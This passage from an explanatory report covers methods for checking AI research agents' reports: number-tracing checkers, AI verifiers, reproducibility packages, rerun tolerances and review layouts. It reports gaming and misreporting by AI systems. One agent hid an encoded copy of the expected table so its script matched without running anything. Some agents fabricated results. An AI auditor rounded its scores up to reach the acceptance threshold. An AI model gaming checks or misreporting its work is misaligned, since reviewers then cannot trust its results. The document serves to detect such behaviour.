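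The researchers also tried replacing the word comparison with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. At similar precision on the labels used for tuning, the embedding version certified 21 numbers, compared with 57 for the original. The exact parts of a label such as "rel_l2_std" matter, since "std" distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean.

The checker's main weakness is coverage. After weighting, it certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper, and about a third of the traceable ones. Of the 126 results it didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so a reviewer who read "not certified" as "false" would be wrong nearly two times in three.

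The researchers looked into 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed:

- For 13, it found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the words belonging to the others diluted the overlap.
- For 6, a decoy matched equally well, as happens in dense grids of similar results.
- For 18, the wrong entry had the highest score. It was usually a line from a log or had a vague label.

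An agent can prevent many of these misses by giving results descriptive labels, using the same terms in the report and putting fewer numbers in each sentence.

On the whole benchmark, the checker finished on 102 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others had files that were too large. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues take this to mean that the two OpenAI models report more traceable numbers. They argue that the checker isn't biased towards any agent's files, because in the labelled sample it recognised about half of Sol's traceable numbers and about half of those from the other agents combined.

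That argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers drew about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, which pushes the recognition rates of different agents together. A checker that recognises a third of traceable numbers also couldn't certify 76% of a paper's numbers, so it must work better on Astra's papers than on most, possibly because they contain fewer numbers. The four it checked had about 28 each, compared with 236 for Claude Opus 5. The certified share partly measures how easy a paper's numbers are to match, though OpenAI's models may well be more careful too.

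### The checker on variant B

Suppose the words around 74.6 in the invented report are "variant", "B", "accuracy", "averaged" and "seeds". The entry for seed 3 has the label "variant B / seed 3 / test accuracy", which gives the words "variant", "B", "seed", "test" and "accuracy". The checker compares exact words, so "seed" and "seeds" don't match. The two sets share three words and have seven distinct words between them, so the score is 3 / (√7 × √5), or about 0.51, which is more than four times the threshold.

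The decoys run from 73.6 to 75.6 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 74.6. None matches any of B's scores. A decoy could match another variant's score, but that entry would share only the words "variant" and "accuracy" and would score 0.32. No decoy reaches 0.51, so p is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the checker certifies the wrong number.

The correct number, 72.8, does worse. Suppose the agent had reported it, and the files contain it with the label "variant B / mean / test accuracy". This entry also scores 0.51, but so do two of the decoys, 71.8 and 72.4, because they are B's scores on seeds 2 and 4. p is therefore 3/11, or 0.27, and the checker leaves the true mean unattributed. This could happen with other averages too, because a mean lies among the values it summarises. Decoys near it are therefore more likely to match real scores than decoys near the score of an unusually good seed.

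A better label would solve half of the problem. If the entry for the mean said "averaged", as the report does, it would share four words and score 0.73. The two decoys would stay at 0.51, so the checker would certify the correct mean, 72.8. But it would also certify 74.6, the score from a single seed, if the agent reported that as the average, because the formula gives "averaged" no more weight than any other word. Recomputing the mean from the five scores, as the claim record does, catches this error.

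### Adding an AI verifier

A language model can take into account a word like "averaged". Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same written guide, context and three best-matching entries that the human annotators saw, and asked it to choose one of the four labels. The model couldn't open any other files.

The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker. But it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with 7 for the checker, and all 19 were real values from the wrong source. So misattribution is the error an AI verifier is most likely to miss. For variant B, the model could flag that an entry labelled "seed 3" isn't an average over five seeds, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on it to do so.

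The model also depends on the checker, which chooses the three entries it sees. If the right entry isn't among them, the model can't find it.

### Which numbers to check first

The two methods make different mistakes, so their verdicts are more useful together. The study compared them on 129 results not used for tuning. Readers can calculate from its published totals how many results received each combination of verdicts.

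| Verdicts | Results | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Only the AI verifier accepts | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the checker accepts | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither accepts | 22 | 3 | 19 |

A reviewer should start with the 27 numbers that the AI verifier rejected, whether or not the checker certified them. Of these, 24 were unsupported. The reviewer should then check the 50 that only the AI verifier accepted, of which one in five was unsupported. The 52 that both accepted need only a spot check. A reviewer who read the first two groups would check 77 of the 129 numbers (60%) and find 34 of the 35 unsupported ones.

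The saving on a real paper would probably be smaller. The sample had a higher share of certified numbers than a whole paper, where the checker certifies about 23%, so the share that both methods accept can't be much higher than that. The reviewer would also have to dismiss the thresholds and other settings that the checker extracts, which this comparison left out. The row for numbers that only the checker accepted has just five cases, and nobody has tested the rule on other papers yet.

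The rule orders numbers only by how likely they are to be wrong, not by how much depends on them. It is also worth checking the source of any number that affects the decision, even if both methods accept it. In the invented project, those numbers are the means of B and the baseline. One of them is wrong although the checker approved it, and checking both takes a minute or two.

### Taking the numbers out of the agent's hands

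Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of the misattributions would disappear if agents inserted values from their result files instead of retyping them. They didn't test this, but some systems already do something similar.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent of the same name, which also appeared in Google's audit of 75 papers. The system builds a registry of every value its experiments produce, including means, standard deviations and individual seed scores. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. Software fills the paper's tables from the registry before the agent writes the text. A program then extracts the numbers from the draft and looks for each one among the registered values for the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the paper. It replaces unmatched numbers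 elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

Filling tables from the registry is the most useful part of this design, as variant B shows. Software would copy B's mean, 72.8, into the table from the registry's entry for the mean. If the agent then wrote 74.6 in the abstract, the check as described might accept it, because the registry also lists 74.6 under variant B, as seed 3's score. But the abstract would contradict the table, and a reader could see that without opening any files.

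The software that displays the report can also check the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a World Bank protocol in which the model tags each number with the identifier of a stored record. The display software compares the number with that record and adds a mark only if they agree. The model can't forge the mark by typing a tick, because the software computes it separately. A number without a mark is unverified, but not necessarily false.

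The protocol lets a team specify how closely a number in the text must match the recorded value. The team can require an exact match, allow rounding, or accept an approximate value if the sentence says "about". In the paper's demonstration, a model gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69%, while the record contained 5.69201612823412. The rule required an exact match, so the software displayed a warning. For an experiment report, it would make more sense to allow rounding to the number of digits shown.

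Solatorio proves that a marked number always matches a record under the chosen rule, but not that the agent chose the right record. If the agent tagged 74.6 in a sentence about five seeds with the record for seed 3, the number would still get its mark. The display can show details of the record when the reader points at the mark, so the reader could notice the error by seeing "seed 3" there. The protocol doesn't yet handle values calculated from several records, so the harness would have to compute B's mean and store it as a separate record.

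Automatic insertion can also leave an outdated number in the report. If the agent fixes a bug and reruns an experiment, the old result may stay in the files with the same label as the new one, and the report may still contain it. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), a case study of one statistics project, describes a check for numbers from superseded runs that compared the manuscript with the notes on which runs had replaced which. A script then reproduced all 77 quantitative claims from the final result files. If the harness marks a run as superseded as soon as a new one replaces it, the checker can more easily exclude the old values from the evidence.

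## Packaging the work so that it can be rerun

Readers can compare a report with the agent's result files to see whether the two agree, but they have to rerun the code to find out whether it can produce those results again. A reproducibility package contains the code, data, environment and instructions they need to do this. The agent has all of these when it finishes an experiment, and they become harder to collect as the machine and files change.

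### What the package contains

The package for comparing variant B with the baseline could look like this. The running times, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Container with the exact version of every library; type of GPU used |
| Code | Git commit, and a copy of the files as they were at launch |
| Data | Download script, with a hash for each file |
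| Seeds | 1 to 5 for each method |
| Commands | One each to rebuild the table, re-evaluate the saved models and retrain them |
| Expected output | Baseline 71.2, variant B 72.8, and the ten separate scores |
| Tolerance | Table: exact after rounding; re-evaluation: 0.1 points; retraining: 1.6 points |
| Cost | Table: seconds; re-evaluation: 10 minutes; retraining: 20 GPU-hours |
| Missing | Trained models for the other 11 variants |

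*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar checklist that authors filled in for the STAI-X 2026 conference. It has one row per figure or table, with the command, expected output, tolerance and running time. Authors also mark each result as fully, partly or not reproducible, and have to explain any that aren't fully reproducible. An agent should label and explain its results in the same way, because a reviewer who knows that a file is missing won't spend time looking for it.

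Providing one command per result seems to make results easier to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four AI agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The agents ran the paper's own main script in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, but in only 160 of the 299 failed attempts that the researchers could classify. Papers with a working script may also be better organised in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

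The command should run every step needed to produce the reported number. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that didn't specify how to combine four distances, and whose released code left out that step. An agent added the distances and reported 60, but the paper had averaged them to get 15.

A container packs a program together with the system libraries and software packages it needs, so that it runs in the same software environment on another machine. Docker is the best-known tool for making one. But a container doesn't include the hardware. Several of the installation failures Salunkhe and colleagues recorded happened because a package had no ready-made version for their cluster's processors.

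A container also doesn't help if the files inside it are incomplete. For *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) tried to reproduce 32 software-engineering papers by hand, allowing eight hours for each. All 32 papers used Docker and had a conference badge for reusable material. For nine of the papers, they could not reproduce any table in that time. Only one of the nine had an inaccessible container, while the others lacked data or scripts, or gave different output each time.

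RO-Crate is a standard for describing the contents of such a package. It adds a metadata file to the folder, listing what each file is, who made it and how it relates to the others. Liu and colleagues point out that a reader can't execute the resulting archive. A team can use RO-Crate to identify the files and a container to run them.

### Testing the package in a clean environment

Code that works on the agent's machine may depend on a library the agent installed days earlier or a file in a folder that nobody copied, like the missing helper files in Google's audit. The agent can find such gaps by testing the package in a new container that has no access to the original folder. The harness should run the test in this order:

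1. Download the data and compare each file with its hash.
2. Build the environment from the instructions alone.
3. Rebuild the table and re-evaluate the saved models.
4. Retrain one seed, to make sure that the training command works.
5. Compare the output with the expected values and record how long each step took.

The first step is worthwhile because Baek and Pradel saw an agent download a "Page not found" web page and mistake it for the archive it was trying to download.

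If an agent carries out the test, the harness should hide the expected values from it. Baek and Pradel gave an agent the table it was supposed to reproduce. The agent stored an encoded copy in its script and had the script decode it, so the output matched perfectly even though the script ran no experiment. Their system, Artisan, therefore replaces the digits in the table with question marks. It runs each submitted script in a fresh container and tells the agent which values were right, but not what the wrong ones should have been. A language model then rejects scripts that copy stored results. Without that check, the number of copying scripts rose from 2 to 21 out of 60.

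Artisan produced a valid script for 44 of the 60 tables, taking 48 minutes and costing $0.45 on average. These were fairly easy cases, since the researchers had already reproduced every table themselves and excluded anything that needed a GPU. The more useful idea is to deliver a script rather than a verdict, because a reviewer can read and rerun the script without trusting the agent that wrote it.

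### Whether packages help the next reader

In ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues' system, agents turn a published paper and its code into a package containing repaired code, environment setup, a launch script for each experiment, and a guide. The guide explains each choice the paper left open and lists every change to the code. The agents write down the intended measurement before running it, and the finished package must pass a test from a clean start.

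The researchers then gave fresh agents either the original code or the package and asked them to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 papers. Averaged over four models, the success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the package, which also cut spending on model calls by about a fifth. The weakest model gained 23 percentage points and the strongest gained 5.5. People had already confirmed that all 1,029 results were reproducible, so the rates would be lower for papers in general.

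The full package helps more than the working folder alone. In a smaller comparison on 287 of the results, one model succeeded 73.9% of the time with the original code, 81.2% with the code, scripts and logs left over from an earlier attempt, and 93.0% with the full package. Removing any one of the package's four parts lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 points.

Packages can also pass on mistakes. Across the four models in one round of the test, 813 failures became successes with the package, but 136 successes became failures. Making the packages cost about $140 per paper in model calls, and for three of the models, reusing them would save that much only after 8 to 13 rounds. An agent packaging its own experiment should spend less because it doesn't have to reconstruct somebody else's decisions, though the study didn't test this.

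Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their Agent-Native Research Artifact. One agent had the artifact and another had the paper and its public code, and both attempted the same ten tasks for each of 15 papers. A language model graded the work without being told which agent had done it. The success rate, weighted towards harder tasks, was 64.4% with the artifact and 57.4% with the paper and code. The agent with the artifact did better on eight papers, about the same on five and worse on two. Its lead was largest on the hard tasks, at 8.5 points.

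Part of that lead probably comes from extra information rather than the format. The software that built the artifacts also read the benchmark's expert rubrics, which contain settings that the papers omit. Wang and colleagues note that the judge used those rubrics for scoring. The artifact also didn't prevent fabrication. One agent that had it made up results, as did two that had the paper and code. The readers in both studies were AI agents, so neither study measures how much a package helps a person.

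### Recomputing, re-evaluating and retraining

"The result reproduces" can mean anything from averaging five saved numbers to repeating the whole experiment. The package should offer three levels of rerun, and the report should state which ones someone has completed.

| Level | What the reviewer runs | Cost for variant B | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The analysis, on saved scores | Seconds | The reported number follows from the saved scores |
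| Re-evaluate | The evaluation, on saved models | 10 minutes | The saved models really achieve these scores |
| Retrain | The whole procedure | 20 GPU-hours | The code and data produce models this good |

Recomputing exposes the false 74.6 at once, but it would not detect a made-up score file. Re-evaluating would detect the made-up file, but not a model trained on the test data, because that model would get the same high score again. Retraining from the supplied code shows where the models came from, but it repeats the error if the code lets test data into the training set.

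Agents don't reliably distinguish the levels. When Baek and Pradel tested their language-model judge on 30 scripts that only processed saved raw data, it classed 11 of them as full reproductions. As a simple safeguard, the harness can record whether the rerun started any training.

RECLAIM tested agents that had only the authors' release to work from, and the best success rate fell as less was released. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the release included code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% without the trained models and 15% without code. The gap between 41% and 27% may be due to chance, since each agent tried each paper only once. The study also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so it doesn't show what the strongest agents can do.

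An attempt cost $12.21 on average, more than three quarters of it for GPU time. Salunkhe and colleagues kept the cost down by choosing the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. Similarly, the agent can mark in its package which result a reviewer with a small budget should rerun first.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining briefly on little data to save compute, and testing only whether the claimed difference has the right direction. That could work for a large effect, but B's lead of 1.6 points would probably be indistinguishable from noise.

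### How close a rerun has to come

A recomputed number should match to the last printed digit. Re-evaluation can give a slightly different result, because different hardware rounds intermediate results differently and may change a borderline prediction. On a test set of 1,000 examples, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Retraining needs a much larger tolerance, which depends on how much the scores vary across seeds.

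If a reviewer retrains B on five new seeds, the new mean may differ from the old one by about 1.6 points by chance. B's standard deviation is 1.12 points, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of 1.12 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.71 points. With ten scores in all, the 95% limit is 2.31 standard errors, or about 1.6 points.

Suppose the new mean is 72.5. This is consistent with 72.8, which is 0.3 points higher, but not with 74.6, which is 2.1 points higher. The calculation assumes that the new scores vary about as much as the old ones. A more cautious version, which estimates the spread from the first five scores alone, allows a difference of up to 2.0 points and leads to the same conclusion.

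The reviewer needed some luck to get such a clear answer. If B's true mean is 72.8, the mean of five new seeds will contradict 74.6 only about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise it will be 73.0 or more, which is compatible with both numbers. Averaging the five saved scores requires no retraining and always shows which number is correct. Retraining is worthwhile for checking whether those five scores were typical of B. The new mean may well be a little lower, because the agent picked B for its high scores.

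Retraining a single seed settles even less. Wang and colleagues compute their tolerances from five reference runs with the formula

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/5)

where x̄ is the mean of the five, s is their standard deviation and t is 2.78 for a 95% interval. They allow at least 1% either way. In their study each reference run repeats the whole reported measurement, so if a paper reports a five-seed mean, each of the five values is itself a five-seed mean. Applied to B's separate scores, the formula gives the range for one new seed: 69.4 to 76.2. The baseline's mean of 71.2 lies inside it. One retrained seed is therefore a good test of whether the training command works and almost no test of whether B is better.

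The agent should set the tolerance before anyone reruns the experiment, because the choice can decide whether a rerun counts as a match. When Wang and colleagues narrowed their interval from 95% to 80%, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate with the original code fell from 68% to 48%. Their tolerance is also two-sided, so a rerun that beats the published score by too much counts as a mismatch.

A tolerance is hard to interpret if nobody has measured how much scores vary between runs. In 76 of the 400 attempts in RECLAIM, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses were mistakes and how many were ordinary variation between seeds or machines. Including every seed's score in the package makes it possible to tell the difference.

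### Right numbers from the wrong code

A rerun can succeed even if the report describes the method incorrectly. If the code trains B for longer than the baseline and the report doesn't mention it, retraining will give 72.8 again. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, looked for such cases in work by AI agents. They started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that searches for models with record benchmark scores. Each was supposed to contain a report, code and results.

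Shen and colleagues could audit only 96. Of the other 92, three lacked the report, ten lacked the code and 79 lacked a dataset or trained model. They class these as unverifiable, not wrong, but a reviewer still can't use them.

Their auditing system, ReAgent, works in two stages. The static stage, which runs no code, turns each claim in the report into a structured entry with the method, dataset, settings, metric and reported value. It then reads the instructions, configuration files and main scripts, follows them to the relevant code and matches each claim with the lines that implement it. This can reveal that a method is missing, that a setting differs from the report, or that the training set contains test data. For each claim that needs a run, the stage also specifies what to execute and what output to expect.

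In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the run and another carries it out. The second agent may fix a file path or a library version but may not change the method. The system stores the commands, logs and outputs with the claim they belong to. After each round, the first agent decides whether the evidence is sufficient or another attempt is worth making.

Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported metrics, but in eight of those the code didn't match the claims. A rerun alone would have passed all eight, while ReAgent's static stage caught seven of them. Of the original 188 repositories, 25 had both results that reproduced and code that matched.

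The manual audit found problems of this sort in 28 of the 96 repositories, whether or not their numbers reproduced. The most common problem was code that differed substantially from the described method (ten cases), followed by leaks of test data or labels (seven). One report credited a fall in error to features that estimate how likely each person was to receive a treatment, but the code used a different technique. Only one repository had typed-in results, and none had an invented dataset.

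Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with an adapted version of the auditor that Luo and colleagues built. All three used GPT-5.4.

| | Static verdict correct | Share of the 28 found | Dynamic verdict correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted auditor | 31% | 100% | – | – |
| Codex | 42% | 68% | 79% | 35% |
| ReAgent | 78% | 82% | 91% | 71% |

The adapted auditor found every problem because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. ReAgent was right 78% of the time, only modestly better than the 71% that a program would have scored by approving every repository. The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories, of which 23 had a real problem, and missed five others that did. It gives a reviewer a much shorter list than the adapted auditor does, but about two in five entries are false alarms. The team that designed ReAgent also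 supplied the correct answers, and all the repositories came from one research system.

### When a rerun fails

A rerun can fail because the result is wrong, the package is faulty or the person running it made a mistake. ReAgent reports a claim as "mismatched" if the experiment ran and gave a different value, and as "blocked" if something prevented a proper run. For one repository, the reported image-quality score was 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, so only the last part of the procedure had run, and ReAgent classed the claim as blocked. A reviewer who saw only the two scores would have suspected a false result instead of asking for the correct file. Checking the file against a hash in the package would have exposed the problem before the run.

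The auditor can also cause a failure. On another repository, Codex took a shortcut to save computing time and concluded that it couldn't verify an improvement to 99.42, but ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got 99.42.

Blocked runs are common. At STAI-X 2026, an agent checked 133 figures and tables from 36 accepted papers, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The code failed to produce output in 85 cases. In 68 of those, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for example because the experiment took hours or used private data, as noted in the checklist. Of the 48 runs that produced output, three still needed a correction or explanation. Dong and colleagues therefore had the agent record separately whether the code ran, what blocked it, whether the output matched, and whether the authors should act. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors, and all 20 were eventually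 closed, although some results remained only partly verified.

The authors' declarations affected the agent's judgement. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on ten papers with blank checklists, the agent asked for action in 72% of its assessments, compared with 58% when the checklists were filled in. The explanations may have prevented false alarms, or the agent may have accepted excuses too readily, and we can't tell which from the counts. The risk of accepting excuses is greater when an agent writes both the experiment and the checklist, so the harness should fill in the running times and missing files from its own test of the package.

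Other projects automate parts of artifact evaluation, the process in which conference volunteers try out the code behind accepted papers. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) is about assessing whether a submission deserves a conference badge. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a set of tools for security research that discards most submissions that lack runnable code and builds an environment for many of the rest. A team could screen its agents' packages the same way and, before a person opens the report, send back any that don't start.

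## Laying out the report and reviewing it in limited time

After a package passes its automatic tests, a person still has to decide what to do with the result, often in only half an hour. The first page of the report should show the decision to be made, the claims it depends on, and which of those claims nobody has checked.

### The first page

*Nomad* (2026) describes a system that explores a topic and writes up what it finds. Its designers note that AI-written reports often overwhelm readers, so theirs open with a summary of the main insight, the core evidence and the main limitations. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in a paper and reports to its reviewer. The report starts with a summary of the worst problems, then lists the claims with definite flaws, the doubtful ones, those the system could not verify and those that held up,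 and ends with the log of code runs. A reader who runs out of time will therefore mostly miss claims without known problems.

The first page for the variant B project could look like this.

| Part of the page | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Adopt B as the new baseline, drop it, or pay for the planned final test (56 GPU-hours) |
| Claim 1: B's mean accuracy is 74.6% | Refuted: the five scores average 72.8 |
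| Claim 2: the baseline's mean accuracy is 71.2% | Confirmed from saved scores; nobody has retrained it |
| Claim 3: both methods had the same training | Not checked |
| Claim 4: B is more accurate than the baseline | Inconclusive: no independent test |
| Deviations from the plan | Agent chose B by test accuracy; agent skipped the final test |
| Failed and omitted runs | 65 runs finished, none crashed; the text covers 10 of them; 28 planned runs never started |
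| Weakest points | B's lead may be partly luck; only one dataset; training lengths not compared |

In the package, ten training runs took 20 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 28 runs planned for the final test would take 56 GPU-hours.

The harness should fill in the statuses, deviations and run counts. The agent can suggest weak points, but it may pick harmless ones, so the harness should also list every main claim that hasn't passed a check.

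### Making unchecked claims look unchecked

Readers can easily mistake a blank space beside a claim for a pass. Every claim therefore needs a visible status, shown in words as well as colour. Each kind of missing answer needs its own label because readers should respond to each differently.

| Status | Meaning | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A check ran and agreed with the claim | Include it in a spot check |
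| Refuted | A check ran and disagreed | Ask for a correction |
| Inconclusive | A check ran but could not settle the claim | Decide whether the decision depends on it |
| Blocked | A check could not run | Ask for the missing file or a working package |
| Not checked | Nobody has tried | Check it or treat it as unverified |

Existing tools make some of these distinctions. Shen and colleagues keep blocked runs separate from mismatches. The ARATest program by He and colleagues gives no verdict when evidence is missing and uses "inconclusive" only for tests that ran.

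The label should also show how far the check went and who did it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) lists the focus and limits of the reviews for each chapter. One entry reports no confirmed error but does not claim full verification because some steps are unresolved. The audit also distinguishes reviews written by people alone, reviews written with AI help, and AI-led analyses that a person checked and took responsibility for.

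A program should assign each claim's status by fixed rules. In FactReview, a language model judges each piece of evidence, and a program turns those judgements into a status. When Yue and colleagues had the model assign the status too, using the same evidence and the complete rules, it labelled 12.4% of problematic claims "supported", compared with 6.8% when the program assigned the status.

Even at the lower rate, 207 of 3,050 problematic claims received a "supported" label, so a claim with that label can still be wrong. Even after a careful check, human annotators left 1,900 of 7,300 claims unverified in the 60 papers whose claims the researchers listed in full.

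### Opening the detail in layers

Below the first page, each claim should lead to the numbers behind it, each number to its runs, and each run to its raw log. The reviewer can then stop as soon as they have enough detail to settle the question.

| Layer | What the reviewer sees for variant B | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "B's mean accuracy is 74.6%", refuted | Whether the claim needs attention |
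| Number | Five scores and their mean, 72.8 | Whether the number belongs to the claim |
| Run | Code version, configuration and times for seed 3 | Whether B and the baseline had equal training |
| Raw log | The line where the evaluation script printed 74.6 | Whether the run happened as recorded |

Each link should open at the relevant line or value so that the reviewer doesn't have to search a folder for it. Evidence should also appear next to the text it supports. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians rated side-by-side charts and text well for locating information, but their reviews were no faster overall.

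A case from FactReview shows why a reviewer sometimes has to open the run. A paper claimed that written instructions controlled the appearance of its computer-generated city scenes. FactReview ran the code once with "university campus" and once with "industrial district". Both runs finished with a normal exit status and produced textures, but the rendering program received identical descriptions, so FactReview marked the claim as questioned. A reviewer who opens the two runs side by side can see this in seconds.

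Anything that could change the decision belongs on the first page. Most reviewers with half an hour will miss that the agent chose B by test accuracy if this appears only in the run records.

### Reviewing an Agent-Native Research Artifact

Liu and colleagues propose a review system for their artifact in which software does the mechanical checks before a person starts reviewing. The system's credential, the ARA Seal, has three levels.

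| Level | Who checks | What they check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | A script | Required files and fields exist, and links between claims, experiments and code work | Seconds |
| 2. Argument | An AI agent, the Rigor Auditor | Evidence fits the claims, claims are no broader than the evidence, and methods are sound; no code runs | Minutes |
| 3. Execution | A coding agent that cannot see the reported results | Central claims hold in small-scale reruns | Hours to days |

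The review has three stages. The first covers structure and argument, and its reports go to both authors and reviewers. Artifacts with structural failures or obviously unsupported claims go no further. The second stage reruns the experiments behind the most important claims within a fixed computing budget. Claims that would exceed the budget are marked as unverified, with an estimate of the computing needed to test them.

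People take over in the third stage. They judge whether the work matters, whether the idea is new, whether the authors framed the problem well and whether the work raises ethical concerns. They also settle disputes when authors contest an AI reviewer's finding.

None of the 30 artifacts in the study passed the structural check on the first attempt, though all passed within three rounds. Broken links accounted for 42% of the failures and missing fields for 31%. One rule requires every project history to include a dead end, which could lead an agent to invent one.

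To test the Rigor Auditor, Liu and colleagues planted five errors in each of 23 artifacts. The auditor found 95 of the 115.

| Planted error | Found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the history records as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow claim becomes a universal one | 23 |
| A claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 |
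| An experiment refers to a claim that does not exist | 5 |

The auditor works through the claims one by one, so it rarely notices an experiment that no claim mentions. Liu and colleagues suggest leaving that error to the level 1 script, which they say already checks for it, as well as for missing experiments and missing fields. So only two of the five error types needed an AI reader. The auditor caught every planted error of those two types, but they were blatant contradictions or exaggerations. The score also counts only how many planted errors the auditor found, so false alarms wouldn't lower it.

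None of the planted errors resembles the false mean for variant B. The claim links to B's real results, so it would pass level 1. Those results are relevant, so it could well pass level 2. Level 3 tests whether B beats the baseline but doesn't check by how much, so the report still needs the recomputation in the claim record.

The auditor was worse at grading than at finding errors. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. In 22 of the 23, it correctly flagged the recommended dead end as critical, but still scored the relevant category 3 or 4 out of 5 when the rubric called for 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should produce findings and a program should compute the verdict from them, which fits the FactReview result. The first page should therefore show an AI reviewer's findings but not its grade.

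Liu and colleagues didn't test the human stage. They also acknowledge that the system lacks safeguards against artifacts built to deceive it.

### The AutoResearch bundle

AutoResearch is an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, separate from the AutoResearchClaw system described earlier. A person writes the instructions in one file, and the agent may edit only a second file, which contains the training code. Each experiment runs for five minutes, and the agent keeps or discards the change based on a validation score.

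*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the project to argue that when agents can run experiments cheaply, people's main responsibility is deciding which claims to accept. It proposes a "research-director bundle" of six documents, most of which have a rough counterpart in Liu and colleagues' artifact.

| Document | Contents | Closest part of the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Objective sheet | Metric, exclusions, budget, stopping rule and standard of verification | Experiment plan |
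| Program boundaries | The agent's instructions, tools, memory and access to outside sources | No dedicated part |
| Discovery trace | Progress for the computing time spent, failed branches and major decisions | History graph |
| Verification ledger | Reruns, who or what did them, failed checks and open discrepancies | Seal certificate |
| Provenance bundle | Data, benchmark versions, retrieved sources and synthetic data used in the search | Evidence and related-work files |
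| Role map | Who set the objective, ran the search, verified the result and approved its release | Origin tags on events |

The artifact has a fixed format, so a script can find a missing field or a broken link. A person has to judge whether the bundle is complete because it has no fixed format, but it records what the agent had access to and who approved the result. A report could link to this information from its first page without adopting the whole bundle.

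*The AutoResearch Moment* has no evidence that its bundle of documents improves reviews, and it warns that people may fill them in without improving the work. It recommends asking for more disclosure when the agent has more autonomy or the claim is more ambitious.

Its most useful idea for a short review is the split verdict. In its example, an agent reports an average gain of 1.8 points in question answering across 12 languages. A reviewer might accept the average gain but not the claim that the method works across languages, because nobody independently reran the experiment on the languages with little training data.

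### A 30-minute review

The reviewer should start with quick checks that could end the review, then examine the claims that the decision depends on. The timings below are a suggestion and assume that the links work.

| Minutes | Step | For variant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Read the first page and mark the claims that the decision needs | Claims 1 to 4 |
| 2–5 | Read the deviations and the list of missing runs | Choice by test accuracy; no final test |
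| 5–11 | Open the main numbers and check what each computation includes | Average both sets of five scores |
| 11–16 | Compare the code and configuration of the methods | Look for longer training or a second change |
| 16–22 | Check six other claims drawn at random | Claims about other variants or settings |
| 22–28 | Judge whether the conclusion follows | Ask whether 1.6 points justifies a new baseline |
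| 28–30 | Record a verdict for each claim and list what remains unchecked | Decide on the final test |

The order also leaves reviewers time to judge whether the runs support the conclusion. A reviewer who starts with the raw log can easily spend the whole half hour confirming that the runs happened.

For variant B, the reviewer finds in the first five minutes that a reported mean is wrong and a test is missing. The reviewer can then return the report or use the remaining time to check for other errors.

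### How much a spot check can find

Suppose a report contains N claims, K of them wrong, and the reviewer checks n at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 60 claims, five wrong and ten checked, the chance of missing every error is (55/60) × (54/59) × … × (46/51), or 39%. The reviewer therefore finds at least one 61% of the time.

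| Claims checked, out of 60 | Chance of finding at least one of five errors | Average number found | Errors still plausible if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42% | 0.5 | Up to 22 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.8 | Up to 14 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.7 | Up to 6 |
| 27 | 96% | 2.3 | Up to 4 |

The last column gives the largest number of errors that a sample would still miss entirely at least 5% of the time. Finding no errors in ten claims is therefore weak evidence that the other 50 are correct. Even checking 20 claims finds fewer than two of the five errors on average, so a spot check is better for deciding whether a report needs more work than for correcting it.

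These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If they have only an 80% chance of noticing each one, ten checks find an error 52% of the time instead of 61%.

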